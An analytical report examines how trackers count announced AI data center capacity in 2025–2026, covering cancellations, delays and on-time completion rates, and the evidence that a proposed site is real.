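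Vermaland, a company that holds land for future development, announced a 3 GW facility in Arizona in 2025. It reportedly cut the project by four-fifths in May 2026 after local opposition, which would leave 600 MW. A tracker that had counted the full 3 GW would now show a loss of 2.4 GW. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein had given the project little credibility. They accept Google's and Amazon's plans at face value, discount those of the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius by about half, and ignore O'Leary's.

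Of the three campuses, the evidence that one may never be built is strongest for Data City, which has missed its date and shows no sign of work. For Utah and Arizona, there are only reports of smaller plans, and a smaller campus could still be built in either state.

### Cloudburst: oversold and still real

Cloudburst, the developer of the 1.2 GW campus near San Marcos, Texas, is a Denver company founded in 2022. When it announced the project in February 2025, it promised the first 50 MW by the third quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues thought even that was unrealistic at the time because many approvals were missing. Cloudburst broke ground in November 2025 and delayed the first 50 MW to the fourth quarter of 2026. The headline of w.media's *CloudBurst breaks ground on 1.2 GW AI data center in Texas* (2025) gave the capacity of the whole campus, although the work was for the 50 MW phase,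 about 4% of the total.

The project has some concrete backing. Cloudburst has a gas supply agreement with the pipeline company Energy Transfer that could fuel all 1.2 GW. On April 21, 2026, Guadalupe County commissioners approved a development agreement and a tax abatement worth an estimated $500 million, according to The Real Deal's *CloudBurst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026). Oladimeji (2026) reports that the company plans three 400 MW phases and expects to finish the first in 2027.

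Cloudburst puts the investment at $14.5 billion, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates the same amount per gigawatt for construction alone, so Cloudburst's figure probably excludes the chips, which tenants would have to supply. Satellite images from June 2026 showed that work on the first building's shell had not started, and Knuhtsen and colleagues did not expect the first 50 MW by the end of the year.

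Cleanview nevertheless lists the campus as 1,200 MW expected in 2026, which is 1,150 MW too high even on Cloudburst's own schedule. Deleting the campus would also be a mistake, because it could leave several hundred megawatts out of a forecast for 2028 or 2029. A more useful entry would list the first 50 MW separately, with a later date.

### Who is behind the announcements

Aurora reduced its 780 GW of announced projects to 277 GW by keeping those that had control of a site, permits or an active interconnection request. It then sorted them by the developer's experience:

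| Group | Aurora's description | Planned capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Little or no record of running data centers | 145 GW | 52% |
| Aggressive scalers | Plans 10 to 500 times their operating capacity | 51 GW | 18% |
| Proven operators | Plans less than 10 times their operating capacity | 81 GW | 29% |

Miller describes the newcomers, which make up more than half of the list, as companies with no history of operating data centers. Kerr's own wording, "very little operational track record", was slightly weaker. Even a "proven" operator may be planning to grow to several times its current size.

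Aurora counted a project toward its 277 GW if it had an active interconnection request, so the total is not a forecast of what companies will build. Because requests are cheap, some duplicates probably survived the screening. Atkinson says less sophisticated developers abandon proposals more often than the large technology companies do. If she is right, newcomers will supply a smaller share of the capacity that gets built than of the 277 GW.

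Other lists give newcomers a smaller share. *Fools Gold* (2025), by the environmental group Sierra Club, cites 451 Research data in which at least 50 US developers with few or no operating data centers held nearly a third of the capacity. Latitude Media reports that Bloomberg put newcomers' share of the capacity planned worldwide by 2032 at 32%. The three lists cover different places and periods, so they don't show whether the share is rising.

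A project can be real even if its developer is inexperienced. Kerr expects inexperience to affect financing and the odds of opening on time, but he does not rule out success. DataOne had never built a data center in the United States before it began the New Jersey campus for Nebius. It missed its targets badly, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it finished the first 50 MW in 10 or 11 months, which they consider very fast for the industry. Total cost is a better reason for doubt than any one company's short history. Aurora estimates that the newcomers' 145 GW would cost more than $6 trillion fully equipped.

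In Pennsylvania, developers had applied for a permit from the state's environmental regulator for fewer than one in five reported data center projects. In August 2026, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply with Strict* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) reported that public databases listed more than 100 projects in the state. Developers had discussed permits with the regulator for 58 projects, applied for at least one permit for 15, and obtained every permit needed for the first phase of 5. The order Shapiro signed that day, *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), gives 20 "facilities" with permit applications, perhaps because some projects include more than one facility.

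Shapiro said that most of the proposals were speculative and would "never be built" (Spotlight PA, 2026). The permit count doesn't prove this, because a project may be too new to need a permit and the list of more than 100 may contain duplicates. Shapiro also had a political reason to stress the weak projects, since he was imposing by order the requirements that the state senate had refused to pass. The order will make later counts harder to compare with this one. Developers now need local approval before the state will issue a permit, so fewer projects may have permits next year even if just as many are real.

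## What does a canceled lease or a paused project show?

When a company cancels a data center lease, another tenant may soon take over the site. The effect on computing capacity depends on how far the project had progressed and what happens to the site afterwards, and news reports often leave out one or the other.

### What a company can cancel

Companies commit to a data center in steps and can back out at any of them. A letter of intent records the parties' plan to make a deal, usually without binding them. A statement of qualifications is another preliminary agreement that usually leads to a formal lease. An option gives a company the right to buy or lease a site before a set date. A signed lease commits the tenant to pay rent, so ending it can be expensive. A company can also stop work on a building under construction.

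Suppose a company planned to use 300 MW at a site and then backed out:

| What the company gives up | What it loses | What remains at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent or statement of qualifications | 300 MW it might have leased | A plan that the developer can offer to other tenants |
| Option on land | A possible location for 300 MW | The land, with any power or permits attached to it |
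| Signed lease | 300 MW it was relying on | The project, though lenders may hesitate without a tenant |
| Construction work | 300 MW for as long as work stops | The unfinished building |

None of these decisions removes operational capacity. They affect forecasts only if the tracker had already counted the 300 MW. A tracker that adds projects once construction starts has nothing to remove when a letter of intent lapses.

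### Microsoft's leases in early 2025

On February 21, 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had canceled US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts". Their note, quoted by Gizmodo, mentions at least two private data center operators and separately describes a slowdown in turning statements of qualifications into leases. According to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025), the analysts had also learned that Microsoft had dropped larger, less firm deals, letting agreements for more than 1 GW on larger sites expire and walking away from several deals of about 100 MW each. The evidence came from "channel checks", or inquiries with companies in the supply chain.

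A second note followed on March 26. Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* reports that Microsoft had dropped 2 GW of pending leases in the United States and Europe over six months and, separately, had canceled or deferred existing leases in the past month. The trade site Data Center Dynamics (DCD) included those cancellations and deferrals in the 2 GW, so it is unclear how much of the 2 GW Microsoft had ever signed for.

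Bisnow called the pullback "significantly larger than previously thought" and cited the 200 MW from February. The 200 MW were signed leases, while the 2 GW were mostly or entirely unsigned, so the two figures don't show a tenfold increase. The February note had already described well over 1 GW of unsigned deals. The six months covered by the March note also include February, so adding the two notes together would probably count much of the same capacity twice.

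The TD Cowen analysts changed their explanation as they learned more. At first they suspected that Microsoft had more capacity than it needed, and stressed that this was only their interpretation. Three days later they wrote that OpenAI was moving to other partners, including Oracle, and that the effect on demand for third-party data centers was "net neutral". Microsoft had given up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January. In March the analysts attributed most of the drop in new leasing to Microsoft's decision not to support additional OpenAI training, but still saw the canceled and deferred leases as a sign of oversupply.

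Investors reacted before the explanation was settled. Shares in the electrical equipment makers Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy fell after the first note, and Nvidia and Broadcom fell 5% after the second. But if OpenAI's demand had moved to Oracle, the total need for power equipment and chips would have stayed about the same.

Microsoft declined to comment on the February note but said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas and still planned to spend more than $80 billion in the fiscal year ending in June. This is consistent with the analysts' note, because a company can cancel leases on buildings due in later years and still spend its full budget for the current year.

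Other companies took over some of the space. According to *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, a Reuters story published by Fidelity, Google took space abroad and Meta took space in the United States. But DCD reported that Meta's share was in Europe. None of these reports gives the megawatts that changed hands, so they show only that the market lost less than 2 GW.

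Microsoft kept expanding. By late November 2026, its Fayetteville site alone had about four times the capacity of the leases canceled in February 2025. Microsoft had also taken over a Texas project that OpenAI no longer wanted. The analysts may still have been right about early 2025, because a company can have too much capacity on order one year and too little the next.

### Who took the space at Abilene?

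In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta was considering the site, and Nvidia had helped arrange Meta's talks with the developer, Crusoe.

Much of the coverage shortened this to "canceled", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, although the original 1.2 GW campus and the 4.5 GW agreement between Oracle and OpenAI both continued. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". A reader who saw only the headlines and Oracle's reply could not have told whether OpenAI had lost a campus, an extension or nothing.

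Three weeks later, an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) reported that the site had a new tenant, Microsoft, and that Crusoe was working on two buildings and a power plant there for the company. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) lists the project as under construction and forecasts 672 MW of IT power, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, for the last quarter of 2027.

The published sizes range from 600 to 900 MW. The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind* gives roughly 700 MW for the lease. The 900 MW figure is the new power plant's planned generating capacity, according to a Crusoe statement in Newsday. w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026) treats it as data center capacity and puts the whole Abilene site at 2.1 GW. Using Epoch's overhead factors, 672 MW of IT power needs 806 to 941 MW of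 facility power, so 900 MW is plausible for the whole facility but about a third too high for the computing equipment.

For a count of all AI capacity, the right correction was to change the tenant's name and update the size and date. A tracker that deleted the expansion in early March and never restored it would leave 672 MW out of its forecast for the end of 2027. One that kept OpenAI's entry and added Microsoft's as a new project would count the site twice. But for an estimate of OpenAI's own capacity, removing the expansion was correct.

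Reports of a cancellation sometimes omit that a new tenant has taken the site. In June 2026, GlobalData's analysts, writing in MEED, cited the Stargate partners' decision not to expand at Abilene as an example of plans being cut back. They did not mention that Microsoft had taken the site more than two months earlier.

### Sites on hold

The same analysts reported that the partners had halted planned Stargate data centers in Norway and the United Kingdom. "Halted" could mean that the partners are waiting for better terms, have given up the sites, or are leaving them to another tenant. Until evidence shows which, a tracker should list the two sites as halted since at least June 2026, with no opening date. They should not count toward a near-term forecast, but deleting them would make it easy to miss a restart or a sale.

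Satellite images can sometimes show that construction has stopped. Epoch AI uses one of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to illustrate how plans change. Construction of the second phase paused in January 2025, about a month before TD Cowen's first note. Epoch concluded that the phase would take longer than planned, a more cautious reading than cancellation. A single image can't show whether the cause was a redesign, an equipment shortage or a loss of interest, and later images are needed to tell whether work has resumed. The pause applied only to the second phase, so it was no reason to remove the first from a forecast.

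### Project Jupiter: a delay in the public record

Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is one of the Stargate sites. Oracle planned to generate its power on site from natural gas, so it needed state air permits and a new pipeline. The public records of the permit and pipeline applications showed problems months before Oracle told investors when it expected to deliver the campus.

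| Date | Permits and pipeline | Oracle's public position |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | State regulators question the emissions limits for two gas plants | |
| March 2026 | The state refuses the pipeline a route across its land and postpones the permit decision to July | Supports the permit applications |
| April 2026 | Federal staff object to the pipeline application | Replaces the turbines with fuel cells |
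| May 2026 | Federal regulators begin a full review | Warns them that delay would endanger the project's aims |
| June 2026 | | Tells investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027 |
| August 2026 | The pipeline company expects a delay to 2027 | |
| September 2026 | | Reportedly sends a force majeure notice; says the project is on schedule |
| November 2026 | The state and the developers ask to postpone the air permit hearing | |

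Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed the first half of this history from the filings. The developers had split the power supply into two gas plants and asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just below the 250 tons at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons and doubted that anyone could enforce the limits. The application for one plant also left open which turbines it would use, "depending on availability for purchase", at a time when buyers waited years for them.

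In early March, Pitcock (2026) still argued Oracle's case for the gas permits in *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*. Eight weeks later the turbine applications were gone, and Oracle (2026) announced up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells instead. The fuel cells would emit far less nitrogen oxide, but they also run on gas, so the campus still depended on the pipeline.

The pipeline contract required service to begin on August 15, 2026, which depended on fast federal approval. ConstructConnect reports that the State Land Office refused five applications related to the project, including one for the pipeline's right of way. Federal staff then objected that a historic preservation document was missing. The developers missed the deadline to supply it, and on May 15 the regulator opened a full review, which made the August date impossible. The Next Web (2026) reports that Oracle told the regulator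 in May that "time is of the essence".

Oracle nevertheless told investors on June 10, nearly four weeks after the full review began, to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues had moved their own forecast for first power to 2029, which may prove too pessimistic. Epoch's date for the whole campus is late 2028. *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review of proposed Project Jupiter* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the pipeline company expected a delay only to 2027, but also that the state refused the pipeline's route a second time. The company's date therefore depends on overcoming that refusal, which it had not done by October.

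Events since then have made early 2027 very unlikely. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) describes finished buildings without power and an air permit hearing that will probably move into 2027. By then New Mexico will have a new governor, who has promised to pause large data center projects on her first day. Oracle has also proposed connecting the project to the local utility, El Paso Electric, and KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026) gives December 8 as the date of the county's vote. The connection would support late construction, testing and emergency backup, so it could bring some equipment into service but would not replace the fuel cells.

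Oracle's September notice cited force majeure, a contract provision that excuses a party from its obligations when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting them. KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*, a Reuters story based on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that Oracle wanted to delay its payments if the campus missed its planned 2028 opening, but did not want to leave. Blue Owl, the investment firm that owns the developer, said the financial commitments had not changed. The right correction was therefore to the opening date, although the notice could easily be mistaken for a cancellation. Oracle's "planned schedule" is also hard to check, because the June guidance was for early 2027 and the September reports gave 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of the campus.

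A tracker that corrects Jupiter's date could still get its size wrong. According to KRWG, the latest design includes 2,462 MW of fuel cells, but the facility will use only 1,600 MW of them. Recording the larger figure as the facility's power would overstate it by 54%.

### Two opposite mistakes

A forecast is too high if it counts projects that will never be built, but removing every canceled project makes it too low, because some of that capacity has been moved, postponed or taken over by another company. If other companies took half of the 2 GW that Microsoft dropped, a tracker's forecast would be off by 1 GW whether it kept the full amount or removed it all.

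Even when a site is abandoned, total capacity may fall by less than the site would have added. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several large manufacturers of electrical equipment are booked for the next three to four years. If a customer drops out, the next one in line takes its place, so another data center may open sooner. Most canceled projects end before they order any equipment, so these cancellations don't free a place in line or remove capacity that was about to be built.

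A developer may also move a project to a new site after local opponents block it. If a tracker adds the new site but keeps the old entry because it hasn't linked the two, it counts the project twice. If it deletes the old entry before finding the new site, it leaves the project out.

### Why cancellations are harder to follow

An announcement usually comes with a press release that names a place, a size and a date, but a letter of intent can lapse without any public document. Developers have little to gain from publicizing a failure. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how developers increasingly withdraw proposals before a vote so that opponents elsewhere cannot point to a rejection. Data City, the Texas campus with no visible work, has no cancellation notice.

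News of a cancellation often comes from unnamed sources or supply-chain inquiries and lacks the details that a tracker needs. TD Cowen did not identify the leases that Microsoft gave up, so an analyst who accepted the 2 GW figure would still not have known which entries to change. A new tenant may announce its project at the same site weeks later, under another name and with a different capacity, as happened at Abilene.

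Reporters also pay more attention to Microsoft or OpenAI than to an unknown developer that has stopped updating its website. Large companies tend to give up sites that others want, while a speculative project may never have had a tenant that could cancel a lease. Reported cancellations therefore probably include too many sites that someone else will use and too few projects that nobody will build.

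## What share of announced capacity is built on time?

Roughly half to three-quarters of the data centers due to open within a year seem to open on time. The investment bank Goldman Sachs puts the historical rate at 72% and says projects with later dates are less likely to open on time. Estimates published in 2026 range from 10% to 72%, mainly because they cover different groups of projects and different kinds of failure.

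Sightline Climate published the most quoted estimate on February 24, 2026. In the firm's *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) wrote that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open before the end of the year. In April the Financial Times used data from SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite. SynMax expected about 40% of US sites to miss their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026).

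GlobalData's analysts published their own count in MEED in June. In August, the CNN journalist David Goldman collected figures from Goldman Sachs, the research company Aterio, and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*.

| Source | Region | Projects or capacity counted | Result |
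|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | World | 16 GW due in 2026, at sites above 50 MW | 5 GW under construction; 30 to 50% expected late |
| SynMax | US | Sites due in 2026 | About 40% likely to be over three months late |
| Goldman Sachs, past record | US | Data centers due within four quarters | 72% on time |
| Goldman Sachs, forecast | US | Capacity due from August 2026 to 2028 | About half on time |
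| Aterio | US | 3,969 planned data centers | 802 (20%) under construction |
| GlobalData | World | 583 projects announced in 2025 | 526 (90%) not begun by June 2026 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | US | 565 GW of plans | 180 GW (32%) expected within a decade |

Only Sightline, SynMax and Goldman Sachs estimate delays. Aterio and GlobalData counted how many projects had started. Van Nieuwerburgh judged how much would ever be built, and he calls two-thirds of the US plans "implausible".

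The two Goldman Sachs figures are not directly comparable, although CNN presents them as a sharp decline. The historical rate of 72% covers projects due within a year, while the forecast of about half runs to 2028, and the bank says later dates are less reliable. Delays may well be getting worse, but part of the drop would appear even if they weren't.

Sightline's figures for 2025 agree fairly well with the bank's historical rate. Wang writes that 26% of the capacity expected that year was late, which leaves 74% on time. She adds that another 10% of projects pushed back their dates "without much notice", so the true on-time rate may be lower. Latitude Media (2026), which interviewed her, gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects rather than of capacity. The two shares would be equal only by coincidence, since a 1 GW campus and a 60 MW building each count as one project.

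Capacity can grow very fast even with a poor record of on-time completion. The American Public Power Association reports Goldman Sachs figures of 8.5 GW added in 2025 and 36.3 GW scheduled for 2027. If only half of the 2027 capacity opens on time, that will still be about 18 GW, more than twice what was added in 2025.

### Which of Sightline's figures are American?

Wang's February report covers the whole world, and Sightline Climate (2026) wrote in its press release that the 30 to 50% figure refers to "global data center capacity". Sightline was tracking 777 sites with 190 GW of capacity, all announced since 2024. About 140 of these projects, with at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. About 5 GW was under construction, mostly in the United States according to Latitude Media, and 11 GW had been announced but showed no visible work.

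The American figures come from a later article by Bloomberg (2026), published on April 1. Citing Sightline, it reported that up to 12 GW was due in the United States in 2026 and that a third of this, or up to 4 GW, was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, and many others, instead compare 5 GW under construction with the American 12 GW, apparently combining the worldwide figure for construction with the US figure for plans.

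Sightline's February report gives no separate delay rate for the United States. Bloomberg's article gives a U.S. rate of "almost half", but the sentence does not attribute the figure to anyone.

### From "30 to 50% late" to "half canceled"

The exaggeration began in Sightline's own headline. Wang predicts delays in the text, but a reader could easily take the headline's phrase, that half of the 2026 pipeline "may not materialize", to mean that half will never be built. On the same day, Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the year's data centers would be late "or may never be built at all".

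Bloomberg then wrote that almost half of the US data centers planned for 2026 were "expected to be delayed or canceled". It took the top of Sightline's range, applied it to the US alone and counted cancellations together with delays. Within days, other outlets changed the claim further. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) presented the forecast as fact, although the article still said "projected". TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* put cancellation first and gave the planned US capacity as "12-16GW", combining the US figure of 12 GW with the worldwide figure of 16 GW. TechSpot (2026) wrote that Sightline expected 30 to 50% of *US* projects to be delayed or canceled, and cited the worldwide 16 GW in support.

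In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported findings from a firm called Currence: 777 sites, 190 GW announced, 16 GW due in 2026, and 5 GW under construction. These figures and the wording about build times are the same as Sightline's from February. A reader who had seen both reports might have thought that a second firm had confirmed Sightline's findings.

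By October the claim was being repeated without the year it applied to. KIRO 7's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), a story based on material from the rigging company ProLift, described nearly half of "all planned projects" as delayed or canceled in its headline. Sightline had estimated delays only for capacity due in 2026, about 8% of the capacity on its list.

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline was tracking only nine cancellations, compared with 777 projects on its main list. The true number of cancellations is probably higher, because developers rarely announce that they have given up. Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. Bloomberg therefore had some reason to mention cancellations, but there is no data to support "half canceled", because nobody had measured how many of the late projects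 were dead.

### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

Knuhtsen and colleagues disputed the claim on June 18, 2026, arguing that Sightline had measured the wrong group of projects. They acknowledged several real delays, including one at a campus in Denton, Texas, where the developer Core Scientific had promised 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025. In satellite images from October 2025, several buildings there still had no cooling units.

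They suspect that Sightline mainly follows large, publicized projects, many of them from inexperienced developers, who are the most likely to be late. This is plausible because Sightline's list starts with announcements from 2024, although a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land. The list would omit a slow but well-planned site announced in 2022 and opening in 2026, but include a newcomer's campus announced in 2025 and promised for 2026. Wang also told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies.

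Much of the capacity due in 2026 was also listed late. In June 2025, Sightline Climate counted 105 projects, totaling 8.9 GW, due by the end of 2026, with 47 already under construction. Eight months later, it counted at least 16 GW due in 2026 alone. At least 7 GW must therefore have come from projects that were added to the list or expanded within 18 months of the end of 2026. Sightline estimates that construction typically takes 12 to 18 months.

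Knuhtsen and colleagues also think that Sightline missed much of the construction underway. They estimate that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW, based on a model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images. That figure is comparable to Sightline's only if it is also limited to capacity due in 2026, since buildings now under construction may open in 2027 or later.

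Sightline's forecast seems inconsistent with its construction data. If 30 to 50% of the 16 GW is late, 8 to 11 GW will open in 2026. Only 5 GW was under construction in February, so the other 3 to 6 GW would have to come from sites with no visible construction. Sites take 12 to 18 months to build, so almost none of these could finish by December. Either some were further along than Sightline could see, or it should have forecast that closer to 70% of the capacity would be late.

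SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (July 2026) also identifies planned capacity with no construction under way. Of the 21 GW that the research group IIR Energy expected to open in 2026, about 2 GW was planned for land that builders had not yet cleared. At least some work had begun on the other 19 GW. SynMax expects 14–16 GW to open in the United States in 2026, more than the 12 GW that Sightline found in developers' plans, as quoted by Bloomberg.

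SemiAnalysis also objects to calling the speculative projects on Sightline's list delayed. It had never expected them before 2028, so in its view they can't be late for 2026. Wang and SemiAnalysis agree that the developers will miss their dates, but disagree about whether the statistics should include those dates. The answer depends on what the statistics are used for. Someone judging developers' promises should include the dates, but someone estimating how much compute will exist in December should have ignored them from the start.

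Finally, the paper cites its forecasts for the end of 2026 as evidence, since they had changed by only about 1% for hyperscalers and less than 5% for colocation in six months. It also dismisses local bans on data centers because they mostly affect places where nobody was building. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there.

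SemiAnalysis sells competing data that the public can't check, and it keeps part of its method secret. It says it "successfully predicted" CoreWeave's 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but in June it could only compare its forecast with CoreWeave's own guidance. It also blames careless estimates made with AI coding tools, but doesn't show that Sightline makes its estimates that way. Sightline says an AI system collects its data and analysts review it.

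A total can also stay steady while many projects run late, as long as others open early or are larger than planned. And SynMax thinks the forecast total is too high. It attributes a forecast of 21 GW for 2026 to SemiAnalysis and expects 14 to 16 GW, a quarter to a third less. SynMax says it has made the same prediction since January, but in April its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) put the likely total at around 10 GW. These differences are a reason not to treat either company's forecast as correct.

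SemiAnalysis is probably right that Sightline's list overrepresents weak projects and misses construction. That makes 30 to 50% a poor estimate for all US capacity, though it may still be accurate for the projects on the list.

### Why the estimates can't be averaged

Trackers have no common definition of "late." Sightline checks whether a project will open by December 31, while SynMax allows three months after the promised date. A building due in November 2026 that opens in January 2027 is late by Sightline's definition but not by SynMax's, and the reverse is true of a building due in March that opens that October.

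The share built on time also depends on which announced date the analyst uses. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes how companies announce a date years ahead and then quietly move it, so SynMax now records both the original date and the current one. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy all told the Financial Times that their Texas campuses were on schedule, while SynMax expected them to be late. The companies may have meant the current schedule and SynMax may have used an earlier one, in which case the statements could both be true.

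A late project can also be counted twice. Some projects that missed their 2025 dates were added to the 2026 list. If one of them is late again, it counts as a delay in both years, although at most one campus is missing. Adding up or averaging annual delay rates therefore doesn't show how many projects developers have abandoned.

Estimates of how many projects have started depend heavily on the projects' age. GlobalData's 583 projects were between 5 and 17 months old when its analysts wrote in June 2026 that 90% had not begun. The analysts say an AI data center takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build. Of the 526 unstarted projects, they considered 31 highly likely to go ahead, 387 moderately likely and 108 unlikely.

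Another 387 projects announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 had not begun. The lower count for 2023, compared with 526 for 2025, could reflect fewer announcements, since the announced value was 78% lower in 2023 than in 2025 and the number of unstarted projects was 72% lower. GlobalData did not publish how many projects developers announced in 2023 or 2024, so these figures do not show whether most projects eventually start.

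Rapid growth in announcements lowers the share of projects that have started, even if every project is eventually built. Suppose developers announce 100 projects in 2023, 200 in 2024 and 400 in 2025, start each one two years later, and finish them all. At the end of 2025, only the 100 oldest projects have started, or 14% of the 700. The other 86% have not started, but it would be wrong to conclude that most announced projects are fictitious, since all of them will be built.

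Most of the data center capacity due in 2027 had not started construction when it was counted in 2026. Early that year, SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* (2026) found no land clearing for 79% of the 2027 targets. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*, which summarizes the Financial Times report, put the share of 2027 projects that had not begun construction by April at 60%. JPMorgan's August figure, which measures capacity, was also about 60%. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) quotes a count of 6.3 GW under construction out of 21.5 GW due in 2027, which leaves 71% unstarted. Many of these sites will be late, but a building due in December 2027 could have started in the summer of 2026 and still open on time.

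The lists also differ in what they include. Aterio counts data centers, so a small server building counts as much as a campus of several gigawatts. Wood Mackenzie, which counts capacity from the first filing or press release, found that 33% of 241 GW was under active development, according to CleanTechnica. A list that starts with requests for grid power gives a much lower share. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large consumers, over 87% of it for data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues call 311 GW of that phantom demand and judge only about 13% of the requested data center capacity to be real.

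Counts of capacity under construction vary almost as much. MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) reports more than 47 GW under construction worldwide in December 2025. The real estate firm CBRE found 5.99 GW in the United States at the end of that year, according to Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?*. MSCI describes its total as anchored in the United States, so its global scope alone probably can't explain the eightfold difference.

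Analysts disagree on how much data center capacity opened in 2025. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW worldwide, Goldman Sachs 8.5 GW, and SynMax about 11 GW in the United States alone. Any completion rate divides one of these counts by the capacity on someone's list of plans, and both figures can be wrong by a factor of two.

Several of the estimates also draw on shared data, so averaging them would count some information twice. Goldman Sachs builds its forecasts on Aterio's schedules, and SynMax checks its images against IIR Energy's list.

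### Following one year's announcements to the end

The way to settle the question is to take every project announced in a given year, freeze the list, and follow each project until it opens or its developer gives up. The analyst would record the promised capacity and date on the first day and never change them. Two rates would then answer most of the questions that people now ask of a single percentage:

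- On-time rate = capacity operating by its original date ÷ capacity originally announced
- Completion rate = original capacity that ever operates ÷ capacity originally announced

Suppose developers announced 10 GW in 2024. They open 3 GW on time and 4 GW a year late, drop 1 GW by shrinking campuses, and abandon the sites planned for the last 2 GW. The on-time rate is 30%, and the completion rate, which includes late openings, is 70%. A newspaper could therefore report that 70% of the capacity was "delayed or canceled", while an investor could report that 70% was built.

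Analysts can estimate completion rates without waiting for every project to finish, which could take a decade. They can use survival analysis, as medical researchers do when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An analyst would calculate what share of projects still unfinished after one year open during the second year, then what share of those still unfinished after two years open during the third, and so on. A project announced 18 months ago contributes to the estimate for its first 18 months only, so it isn't counted as a failure just because it is recent. Abandoned projects need a separate category, with a rule for when to presume that a project with no recent news has been abandoned. Without that rule, a campus like Data City could be counted as unfinished forever.

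No published study seems to measure what share of announced data center capacity is built on time. The closest is *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, SynMax's test of its own product. It uses IIR Energy's list from September 8, 2025, which showed 168 projects totaling 11 GW due by June 30, 2026. Half of that capacity, 5.5 GW, opened on time.

Yet about 10 GW opened in that period, according to SynMax, because projects added to the database after September 8 contributed another 5.3 GW. (Together with the projects already listed, that makes 10.8 GW, so one of the figures must be loosely rounded.) Someone who trusted the list would have forecast 11 GW and been nearly right about the total, but wrong about where half of the capacity would come from. The added projects were probably already under way in September and missing from the database, since few developers can plan and build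 a data center in under ten months.

Projects missing from the September list mattered as much to the national total as the late ones. An analyst who had discounted the list by 50% would have forecast 5.5 GW, a little over half of what opened. Missing and late projects can offset each other in a national total, but not in an estimate of where the capacity is.

SynMax also compared the promised dates with how quickly builders had finished similar sites. For 12 of the projects, the promised date was earlier than SynMax considered possible. Eleven of them were late, and the exception had only 30 MW. Some delays can therefore be predicted months in advance from the state of the site, which supports SemiAnalysis's complaint about counting impossible dates.

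The test has limits. SynMax was advertising a forecasting service, and SynMax measures the completion of construction, which can come before a site has power and working chips. The list contained only projects due within ten months, so it provides no evidence about campuses that developers announced for 2029. The test ended on June 30, so the 5.5 GW that missed its date may have opened in July or may never open.

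Completion rates are easier to study for power plants than for data centers. The US government has published a monthly list of planned and operating generators since 2015, so anyone can compare old and new editions to see which planned generators were built. SynMax points out that data centers have no equivalent. The EIA is planning a mandatory survey that could provide one if it asks about planned sites as well as existing ones and the agency keeps past responses.

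## What evidence shows that a site is real?

Until a mandatory survey exists, analysts have to judge each project from the evidence its developer produces, which can cost anywhere from almost nothing to billions of dollars. They can rank this evidence by how much the developer would lose by producing it and then abandoning the project, since a developer with no firm plan to build will usually stop before the losses get large.

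| Evidence | Loss if the developer walks away | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Some reputation | Someone wants the project known | Nearly everything |
| Queue filing | The study fee | Someone has asked for power in a particular area | Whether the developer has also asked elsewhere |
| Land purchase | Little, if the land keeps its value | Control of a location | Power, permits and tenant |
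| Permit | Fees and months of work | A regulator has accepted a specific design | Whether anyone will build that design |
| Signed power agreement | Depends on the contract | A source and an amount of power | When the power will arrive |
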